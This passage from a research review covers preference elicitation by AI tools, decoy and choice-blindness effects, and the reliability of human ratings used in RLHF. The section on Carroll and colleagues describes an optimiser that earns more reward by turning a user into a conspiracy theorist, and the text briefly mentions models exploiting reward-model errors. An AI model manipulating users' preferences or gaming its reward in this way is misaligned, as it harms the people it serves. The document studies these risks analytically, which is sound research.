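The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.028). People in the interview group also liked 56% of the posts in their second feed, compared with 50% in their first. Written guidance on what to think about produced no significant improvement.

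Some of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions to the ranking system rather than from the interview itself. After the interview, the language model wrote a long, structured description of the feed, with examples of posts that deserved high or low scores, whereas people in the guidance group wrote their own descriptions. Having a language model rewrite the guidance group's descriptions in the same format would have tested this explanation.

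Some interviews produced too many requirements. One person wanted posts about Star Wars, but the feed made after the interview contained fewer of them than the original feed, apparently because the extra preferences reduced the weight of the main one. The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could encourage someone to ask for a combination that few posts matched. Interviewed people also rated the posts in their original feed lower than the guidance group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more demanding.

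### When questions do better

Questions work well when the person already knows the answer. Saracay and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics to identify these cases. A shopper can usually state immediately what she prefers for a search feature, such as price. For an experience feature, she needs to see some options. For a credence feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, she needs someone to explain what difference it makes.

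In one study, researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. For each feature, people could answer the question, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten outright. People stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

These percentages don't show that examples work better than explanations, because people chose which kind of help to get and may have asked for explanations of the harder features. The researchers also counted any written preference as a success, so some of the answers could be non-attitudes. A control group that only heard the question again would have shown how many people answer when pressed. The study does show that the same feature can need different treatment for different people, since gender was the only feature everybody classified the same way. *Elicitive User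 Interfaces* (2026) likewise reports that responses to elicitation varied more between people than between tasks.

Saracay and colleagues also built simulated shoppers that follow these rules and had five language models help them find a particular item. Given the shopper's full preferences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to the right item 94% of the time. When it had to draw out those preferences in up to five turns of conversation, this fell to 28%. No model exceeded 56% this way in any of the three catalogues (clothes, films and books). GPT-5.2 succeeded 57% of the time when a plain question could draw out every preference, but only 28% when some preferences required examples or explanations. Stronger models have come out since.

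The models typically gave no explanations, and they often described examples by repeating features the shopper had already mentioned. An example can't reveal a preference about a feature that its description leaves out. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's product descriptions with complete ones, the share of preferences the model brought out rose from 44% to 61%.

Even someone with fixed goals can be hard to question well. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave language models planning problems in which the user had unstated goals, and none of the models asked about them unprompted. The researchers then had the models question another language model, which played the user and knew all the goals. After asking questions, Google's Gemma identified exactly the right hidden goals in 55% of cases in a block-stacking problem, up from 18%. But Qwen's share fell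 from 56% to 52% in a problem about planetary rovers. The simulated user sometimes gave misleading answers, and the models more often added goals the user didn't have after asking questions.

Questions can also make people less critical of the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before it answered. Some answers contained a deliberate mistake, such as recommending a lock that the user could install herself, as she wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

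| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted an answer with a mistake unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made the answers more personal, so people had good reason to accept more of the correct ones. But they also accepted more of the faulty ones. Among people who had answered the two questions, 60% accepted an answer with a mistake in a part that one of the questions had covered, compared with 43% when the mistake was in the part that neither had covered. Perhaps they felt that the assistant already understood what they wanted in the parts it had asked about.

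Someone who skims a draft has less chance of noticing what she dislikes about it, so people who read less may also discover fewer preferences, though Zheng and colleagues didn't measure this.

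## When an example changes what a person wants

A letting agent who picks the flat that his client sees first may also settle whether she comes to insist on light or on quiet. If she would have come to want light whichever flat came first, he has drawn out a preference that she already had or was disposed to form. If a different first viewing would have left her wanting something else, he has planted one. He may do this by accident. But an agent with many quiet flats and few bright ones would profit from first showing her one above a noisy bar, and he wouldn't have to say anything false. (The higher rents that some FlatFinder students accepted after seeing suggestions could have come about in either way.)

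### A third option that changes the choice between two

In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the decoy effect, in which adding an option that few people want makes another option more popular. A decoy, such as Carlson and Bond's inferior third hotel, is worse than one existing option in at least one respect and better in none, but it is better than the other existing option in at least one respect.

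The compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular because it is now the middle one, doesn't require an inferior option. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a $170 camera and a better $240 one, and half chose each. When they added a third camera at $470, 57% chose the middle one and 22% the cheapest. Among people who chose one of the original two cameras, the middle one's share therefore rose from 50% to 72%.

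Both effects can arise in a critiquing session. Suppose the student from the housing example cares only about rent and distance, and can't decide between o1 (400 francs, 17 minutes from the university) and o4 (600 francs, 5 minutes). If the tool also shows o2 (500 francs, 32 minutes), o2 acts as a decoy for o1, which is cheaper and closer. If it instead shows o3 (600 francs, 14 minutes), o3 acts as a decoy for o4, which costs the same and is closer. The counting rule for suggestions would rate o2 and o3 equally because exactly one home dominates each, even though o2 pushes her toward o1 and o3 pushes her toward o4. Showing o6 (700 francs, 2 minutes) would make o4 the compromise between o1 and o6. If she then chose o4 and told the tool that distance mattered most to her, the preference model would keep that statement long after the tool stopped showing o6.

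Attempts to replicate the decoy effect have had mixed results. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it when people compared numbers, but mostly not when they saw pictures or tried the products. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 clearly succeeded. Huber and his co-authors replied that a decoy works only if people notice that it is inferior and have no strong preference between the other options. A search tool that lists rents and distances in a table makes an inferior flat easy to notice, so it may be more likely to produce the effect than an agent who takes people to see flats.

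### Liking an option more after choosing it

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, people rate a set of items, such as posters, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall.

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that ratings would rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one even if choosing had no effect. Suppose a woman's stable liking is 6 for poster A and 8 for poster B, but each rating she gives is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. By chance, she first rates both at 7. She then chooses B because she likes it more. Her second ratings will average 6 for A and 8 for B, so on average the chosen poster gains a point and the rejected one loses a point, although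 her tastes haven't changed.

Chen and Risen checked this by having some participants rate everything twice before choosing. Their choices couldn't have affected these ratings, but the ratings still moved apart in the expected way. In the first experiment, people who chose after the first rating and before the second showed no additional change. In a second experiment, which made the choice more important to participants, the additional change was marginally significant (p = 0.06).

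Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the usual experiment 10,000 times with people whose preferences never changed. Ratings of the chosen and rejected options still moved apart after hard choices and hardly at all after easy ones, the pattern cognitive dissonance theory predicts. Izuma and Murayama then pooled four experiments that had dealt with the problem of ratings moving apart without a change in preference. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), less than half the 0.61 found in an earlier review.

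One of the four experiments ensured that participants' choices could not reflect what they already liked. Participants thought they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed for two milliseconds, but the screen had shown only meaningless strings of letters. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, although the result was significant only on a one-tailed test. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* (2017) reports no change after a similar blind choice between landscapes. That experiment had 44 participants, and an experiment of that size would miss an effect of 0.26 more than half the time.

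Choosing probably changes preferences, but only slightly. In a critiquing session, people choose every time they ask for "more like this", and each choice also determines what they see next, so small changes might add up. Chen and Risen's argument also applies to studies of such tools. If users rate their chosen flat higher at the end of a session than at the start, the tool may not have changed their tastes, because they may have already liked the flat more than their first rating showed.

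### Defending a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden found a way to make what people believe they chose differ from what they actually chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), they showed 40 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs, participants then picked up their chosen photograph and explained their choice, but in three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the other photograph.

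Participants noticed 11% of the 120 swaps immediately and another 9% when they rated the faces. They may have noticed another 13%, judging by what they said at the end. In the remaining cases, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. The researchers call this choice blindness.

Everyone then chose from the same pairs again, this time with no swaps. They picked the same face as the first time in 93% of the unswapped pairs, but in only 57% of the swapped ones, and in 44% when they hadn't noticed the swap. Chen and Risen's criticism doesn't apply here, because the experimenters decided which pairs to swap, so errors in measuring people's tastes should affect both kinds of pair equally. When participants later rated the faces one at a time, the originally chosen face led by 1.2 points in the unswapped pairs and by only 0.2 in the swapped ones, which suggests they weren't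 just repeating the choices they remembered.

With faces, the change seems to fade. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore. Participants noticed 17% of the swaps as they happened. The table shows the rating of the originally chosen face minus the rating of the other one, in standard deviations of each person's ratings, for the 25 people who rated the faces again about two weeks later.

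| | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose, with no explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The result was different for political opinions. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 people mark on a scale how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as putting the state back in charge of Sweden's elementary schools. The software secretly moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale, and the experimenter then went over four answers with them, including those two. Participants corrected only half of the altered answers. When they answered again a week later, their opinions were still shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among people who had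 been asked to explain those answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

The contrast with the faces may come from the reasons people gave. Someone who has argued for state-run schools can remember the arguments and still find them convincing a week later, but a remark about a stranger's smile gives her little to remember or be convinced by. This is a guess, because the experiments also differed in method and length of delay.

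People also miss swaps of things they taste, smell or read. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly swapped jams and teas in a tasting, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers and sometimes showed them the rejected one as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". But participants saw only one answer when they wrote their reasons, and had no personal stake in either. Some may have forgotten which answer they had picked, so the 91% doesn't measure how often a swap would change what people like.

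An honest search tool could accidentally have the same effect as the card trick. Apt Decision sometimes added features to a tenant's profile that she had never asked for. A language model that interviews someone and summarises her wishes can also get one of them wrong. If she overlooks the mistake and the model asks why the mistaken wish matters to her, she may come up with reasons and end up wanting it.

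### No display is neutral

A tool that avoids suggestions and lets people say what they want unprompted still affects the outcome. The shopper who saw only heavy laptops never asked for a light one, and the student whose website asked about the type of housing ended up looking only at apartments. Even a complete list has to put some option first. In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran argue that no system that structures an interaction is neutral, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder.

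Designs can still differ in how acceptable they are. An estate agent influences his client whether he picks the first flat at random or to clear his unsold stock, but only in the second case is he using her for his own ends. Designs also differ in how easily people can undo the influence. It is easier to undo if, for instance, people can see the whole catalogue and delete preferences they stated earlier.

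Doctors face the same difficulty when they ask for consent. Slovic recounts a 1991 argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean. Patients used to leave decisions to their doctor. Under the newer model of shared decision making, the doctor informs and advises the patient, who takes primary responsibility for the decision. This is supposed to respect the patient's autonomy and protect the doctor from the charge of imposing a treatment. MacLean objects that this justification fails if the patient forms her preference while the doctor informs her, describes the options and asks for her answer, because the doctor has then helped construct the preference that is supposed to authorise the treatment.

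MacLean concludes that doctors should do this consciously while avoiding domination, and that consent requires a more involved and interactive conversation than usual. He offers no simple rules for telling help from domination. Slovic suggests that doctor and patient weigh reasons together until they have a strong rationale, which might also protect the patient from regret. The Swedish experiments are a reason for caution, because people who explained opinions that weren't theirs moved further towards those opinions. A patient who has worked out good reasons for an operation will probably feel surer of her decision, even if she would have found equally good reasons against it in a different conversation.

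### An optimiser that gains by changing the user

AI researchers usually represent what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that scores each action a system might take, and train the system to earn the highest total score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the scores depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In their simplest example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. He scores the two actions as follows:

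| Bob's state of mind | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state, and the system adds up the scores he gives at each step, based on his state at that step. Over T steps, doing nothing earns 10T. Always showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 at the first step, while he still objects, and earns 100 at each of the remaining T − 1 steps, for a total of 100T − 200. Doing nothing is better over two steps (20 against 0), but over three or more the system earns more by changing Bob (100 against 30 for three steps), although he would originally have scored those three steps at −300.

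Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but it would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he already were one. It can also make people miserable, as in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the system encourages him, but he hates being a poet once he becomes one. Scoring by Bob's final preferences is worse, because the system can score higher by converting him even if it has only one step. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance, because people judge an answer when it may already have persuaded them.

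Making the system ignore the future is not enough either. Such a system would choose clickbait, which gets a reader's attention now but loses her trust later, whereas a system that considered later effects might not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules and find that each can either lead to undesirable influence or be too cautious to be useful. Their most cautious rule allows a course of action only if, in every state of mind they could be in, the person would score it at least as high as doing nothing. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only option that meets this condition.

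They also describe Diana, who is lying tired on the couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but if she gets it she will be energetic and glad of it. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the other system should leave Bob alone needs a rule that uses more than the scores.

The analysis therefore leaves open which of a person's states of mind should have authority. It also assumes that the system knows all the scores and has the option of doing nothing. The second assumption fits search tools poorly, because they have to show something.

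### Conditions on acceptable change

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and try to set limits on how they do it. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. A tenant may want the flat with the roof terrace now, while the rent would undermine her goal of saving for a deposit. While trying to improve a person's well-being, a system would have to meet five conditions:

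- Inner coherence: it creates no more than a set amount of conflict between the layers.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, the person doesn't regret how things went by more than a set amount.
- Bounded influence: her preferences stay within a set distance of where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that affect her preferences don't grow, on average.
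- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

Bob would endorse his conversion afterwards, so requiring reflective endorsement wouldn't protect him. A strict limit on influence, with doing nothing as the baseline, would protect Bob but also stop the trainer from nudging Diana. Requiring epistemic integrity can separate the two cases if the conspiracy theories are false, because Bob's new preferences would rest on errors and Diana's need not. But it doesn't help with the woman choosing a flat, who can come to want light or quiet without believing anything untrue.

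The formula for bounded influence can also miss a tool's influence, because it compares the person's average preferences under the system with her average preferences under the baseline. Suppose that without a tool the woman would give light and quiet equal weight, 0.5 each. Depending on a coin toss, a tool pushes her either to 0.8 for light and 0.2 for quiet, or to the reverse. The average is still 0.5 each, so the formula gives an influence of zero, although she ends up far from the baseline either way. Measuring the distance from the baseline for each outcome and then averaging those distances would fix this.

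Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the layers, the conflict and the distances, where to set the limits, and which baseline to use. They don't claim that their conditions are the only correct ones. They also note that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements, and the framework mainly makes that decision visible.

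### How to test whether a preference was planted

The most direct test is to randomise the examples. A tool could show bright flats first to half its users and quiet flats first to the other half, then let everyone look through the whole catalogue before they say what matters to them. Suppose 60% of the first group and 40% of the second ask for light. Then for at least 20% of people, the answer depended on which flats came first. The true figure could be as high as 100%, if 60% of people would ask for light only after seeing bright flats first and the other 40% only after seeing quiet flats first. Equal percentages wouldn't prove that the examples had no effect, because opposite effects could cancel out. The test also can't identify which people the examples influenced.

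An agent can use counterexamples with one person at a time. When the woman says she wants light, he could take her to a dim flat with a view of a garden. If she likes it, she probably minded the brick wall more than the darkness, and he can correct his notes. If she turns it down, her wish for light at least isn't limited to flats that face brick walls. But a wish that he planted could pass this test too, and people sometimes stick to an earlier answer just to be consistent, as one of the EvalGen participants did. The garden may also give her a new wish, so the agent can't treat a counterexample as a neutral measurement.

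A tool could also disclose its selection rule by telling a random half of its users, "We showed you this flat because people who see it often ask for more light." If these users withdraw the wish more often than the others, some people's wishes depended on not knowing how the tool chose its examples. This is relevant to MacLean's worry about domination, because influence that works only while people are unaware of it is hard to reconcile with their consent. The example may still have created a wish that users keep after disclosure, because people are bad at recognising what influenced them. Wu recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason. Disclosure can also mislead if users give up a wish of their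 own because they are annoyed at the tool.

Asking people again later can identify preferences that were only a reaction to what was on display. This would have worked with Taya's participants after two weeks, because by then the swaps no longer affected their ratings. But Strandberg's participants still leaned towards opinions they had never expressed, so a preference that lasts a week isn't necessarily one the person would have formed anyway. Asking again is more informative if the examples were also chosen at random. If people who saw bright flats first still ask for light more often a week later than people who saw quiet ones first, the order of the viewings has had a lasting effect on what they want.

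Another problem with later endorsement is that the person giving it has already changed, as Bob has. The agent could partly address this by asking his client at the start what kinds of influence she would welcome. She might be happy to discover neighbourhoods she doesn't know but not want him to talk her into a higher rent. Her answer would give her earlier self some say, but only about changes she can foresee. One reason to show people examples is that they can't foresee everything they will care about.

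## What the human ratings used to train AI measure

Datasets of human ratings for training language models rarely include a second answer from the same person to the same question, so developers can't easily tell whether a rating reflects a settled view or one the person made up on the spot.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the three usual stages of RLHF. First, a language model learns to imitate good answers written by people. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point, because it could otherwise learn to exploit mistakes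 in the reward model.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry formula, named after a 1952 article by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to a prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two options have equal rewards, a person has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A difference of 1.1 gives the higher-reward option a 75% chance, and a difference of 2.2 gives it 90%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing. In the formula, the rewards are fixed and any variation in people's choices is due to chance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the formula as a local approximation that doesn't claim human values are literally a single number. That defence is reasonable, but it leaves open what the formula approximates, because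 the same choices can come from very different states of mind.

Suppose people choose answer A over answer B in 75% of comparisons. The formula gives A a lead of 1.1 in each of the following cases, although the cases differ in how people would choose if asked again.

| What produces the 75% | Same choice again, same wording | Same choice again, other wording |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans weakly towards A and chooses it three times in four | 62.5% | 62.5% |
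| Everyone chooses A under one wording, used in three quarters of comparisons, and B under another | 100% | 0% |
| Three quarters of people always prefer A, and the rest always prefer B | 100% | 100% |
| Half of the people always prefer A, and the rest have no preference and pick at random | 75% | 75% |

In the first case, the lead of 1.1 describes a weak preference well, but in the second it mostly reflects how often the developer used each wording. If the developer used both wordings equally often, A's share would fall to 50% without anyone changing their mind.

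When people firmly disagree, as in the third case, fitting one reward to all of them amounts to choosing a voting rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that comparing answers two at a time can't identify how preferences are distributed among different types of people, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

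### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences before working out how to combine them. They divide responses into four types and recommend a different treatment for each:

- Non-attitudes carry no information about what people want. Developers should exclude them or give them less weight.
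- Constructed preferences carry some information, but developers should interpret them cautiously and improve the way they ask.
- A measurement artefact comes from misreading the answer or misunderstanding the task. Developers should fix the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, even if they haven't fully worked it out. Developers can train on it and take account of differences between people.

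The idea of non-attitudes goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many people seemed to have no opinion for the survey to measure. Later research suggested that such people answer anyway to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results change markedly when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

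In 1992, John Zaller proposed a different explanation: people hold many considerations for and against a policy and answer from whichever come to mind. Someone who supports a tax one month and opposes it the next may care about both the schools it would pay for and the cost to her family, so each answer reflects something she cares about even though her answers change. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that non-attitudes and constructed preferences overlap, but distinguish them by whether the content gives people anything to have a preference about.

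### Matching similar questions

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets of human ratings. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored the models' responses with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show people the number. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. They rated requests to an AI system rather than its responses, so their ratings are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

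Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that represents each prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They looked for pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is the maximum. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

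But similar prompts don't always deserve similar scores. The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that the prompts in four of those pairs differed in ways that should affect the ratings. In one pair, the first prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the second asked the same about teenagers. In 106 observations from these four pairs, people gave a rating more than 15 points higher to the prompt that the researchers considered worse. The 35.7% figure counts these observations as inconsistent, but the researchers' closer analysis counts them as correct.

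That closer analysis found strong inconsistency in 78 of the 673 observations, or 11.6%. For the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. The figure was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24% for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the reactor requests 100 and 0. But one request mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned maximising power output, and the first scored 15 points higher on average. Some people may therefore have seen a real difference between sabotage and recklessness.

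The PRISM figure has a similar weakness. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical model answers as well as identical prompts. An appendix gives a much higher rate of inconsistency, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, apparently because it includes pairs with the same prompt even if the answers differ. PRISM showed people up to four models' answers to their opening prompt, so many of these pairs are probably different answers to the same question, and people were supposed to score those differently.

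### Identical answers with different scores

The researchers then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified the 44 cases as follows:

| Type | Cases | Share | Average gap in points |
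|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | 33.1 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 9% | 31.0 |
| Genuine but not fully formed | 1 | 2% | 22.0 |

These shares cover only cases selected for a gap of at least 15 points, so they don't mean that 57% of PRISM's ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends largely on content. For instance, the researchers decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, and classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They treat the close match between content and type as support for their categories, but the match partly results from how they assigned cases to those categories.

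All 25 non-attitudes concerned such pleasantries or questions of fact. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those was a non-attitude. The analysis therefore gives little support to the researchers' concern that non-attitudes are a particular problem for judgements about values.

In some of the 44 cases, the person may have scored the identical answers at the same time. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed two answers from the same model together, and these could be identical. One of the repeated prompts was "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled", which few people would type twice. The model had repeated the sentence back, and the person scored the two copies 91 and 50. If both were on the screen at once, she didn't change her mind. She may not have read them, or she may have thought she was supposed to pick a favourite. The three scores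 for the greeting must come from at least two turns, but the whole task took only 70 minutes on average.

### The harm labels that changed

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect the overall result. For each person in PluriHarms, they took the prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and measured how much the person's scores varied. They divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of the same number of that person's scores, and called the result the inconsistency ratio. When they split the raters at the median ratio, the more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful, by an average of 13.2 points.

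However, the ratio compares scores for different prompts, so careful distinctions between them can look like inconsistency. Suppose five prompts on a theme range from mild to severe. One person gives all of them 100, and another gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Both may be applying a clear standard, but the first gets a ratio of zero, and the second gets a higher ratio and a lower average score. Differences like this could produce the link between consistency and strictness even if everyone's judgement is stable.

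The article's abstract reports that removing the inconsistent raters changes the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from everyone, removing the less consistent half of the raters changed 17 labels, or 11.3%, and removing the more consistent half changed 11. The abstract's figure seems to add these two results, which together make 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%.

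Labels in PluriHarms also change easily, because its designers aimed to take 84% of the prompts from the middle of the range of harm. Removing half of the raters at random would probably change some labels, but the researchers don't report how many. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether their way of filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

### Inattention and richer models of noise

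Tired or careless people could produce many of the same inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear cases consistently, and that they vary with wording and content. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain all of them. But a person can pass an attention check and still skim the next item, and people may skim more when the content is boring.

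Watching people read can help separate carelessness from indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that people who agreed about which of two answers was better were more likely to have reread the text, while people who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the answers at least twice. This suggests that some disagreement comes from people who are trying hard to decide. However, the study compared different people, not one person's answers at different times.

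Another objection is that statisticians can already model messy answers by giving each person a separate error rate, adding an effect for each wording, or assuming that some people answer at random. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the four types need different treatment, so combining them in one noise term would hide what a developer needs to know. They also argue that the errors lean towards leniency, but that claim depends on the doubtful inconsistency ratio.

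A richer model could distinguish all four cases in the 75% table, but only if the same people answered more than once and under both wordings. No model can estimate the effect of wording from data in which the wording never varied. Even with the right data, a model can't determine which wording's answer should count.

Choices that look erratic can also turn out to be consistent under a richer model. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studied how people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Its model first simplifies each piece of information and then combines the results, for example with the Bradley-Terry formula. One person might care whether a patient has any children to support but not how many. A model that adds a fixed amount to a patient's score for each child would mispredict some of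 this person's choices and treat the errors as noise. The two-stage model predicted choices at least as well as earlier models.

### Four checks and their blind spots

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into data collection. Each check asks for the same judgement under different conditions:

| Check | Procedure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Repeat the question later | A person who remembers the first answer, or who reacts to the same irrelevant cue both times |
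| Wording | Ask the question in equivalent words | An influence that both wordings share |
| Order | Swap the positions of the two answers | Anything that affects both positions equally |
| Related items | Compare answers that involve the same value | A person who consistently applies a standard the developer didn't intend |

A person can fail a check and still have a preference. Someone who leans weakly towards A and chooses it 75% of the time will repeat their choice only 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone choosing by coin toss. Others, like the wary tenant, may find different information in two wordings that were meant to be equivalent.

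Ratings can pass every check and still measure different things. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both could answer consistently for months, and a developer who averaged their ratings would be combining answers to two different questions. To discover this, someone has to ask raters how they understood the word, or test whether groups of raters respond differently to particular items.

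The cheapest version of these checks repeats 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In the researchers' example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank people precisely. If a person gives the same answer to 16 of 20 repeated items, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

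### When people judge the same thing again

In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary kidney patients in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. They deliberately repeated six of the pairs, showing each twice in every session with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. They analysed the answers of 404 people who had passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

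On average, people departed from their usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were more evenly balanced. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time would answer differently 32% of the time if shown the same pair on two randomly chosen occasions. A Bradley-Terry model trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent one.

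Some people relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, although a developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from those that reflect what people had worked out.

Comparisons of chatbot answers, which RLHF usually trains on, can be just as unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Judgements that one answer was "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on comparisons where people had called one answer "much better". The percentage is rough because only ten people took part, but close cases were also the least stable in the kidney study.

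Even experts can judge the same work differently the second time. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts marked errors in descriptions of video clips and repeated some of the work. Kappa, the measure of agreement, is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. For Italian descriptions, it was 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing but only 0.19 for failing to name a character. The expert has to judge whether a description needed the name, even though a missing name sounds like a matter of fact.

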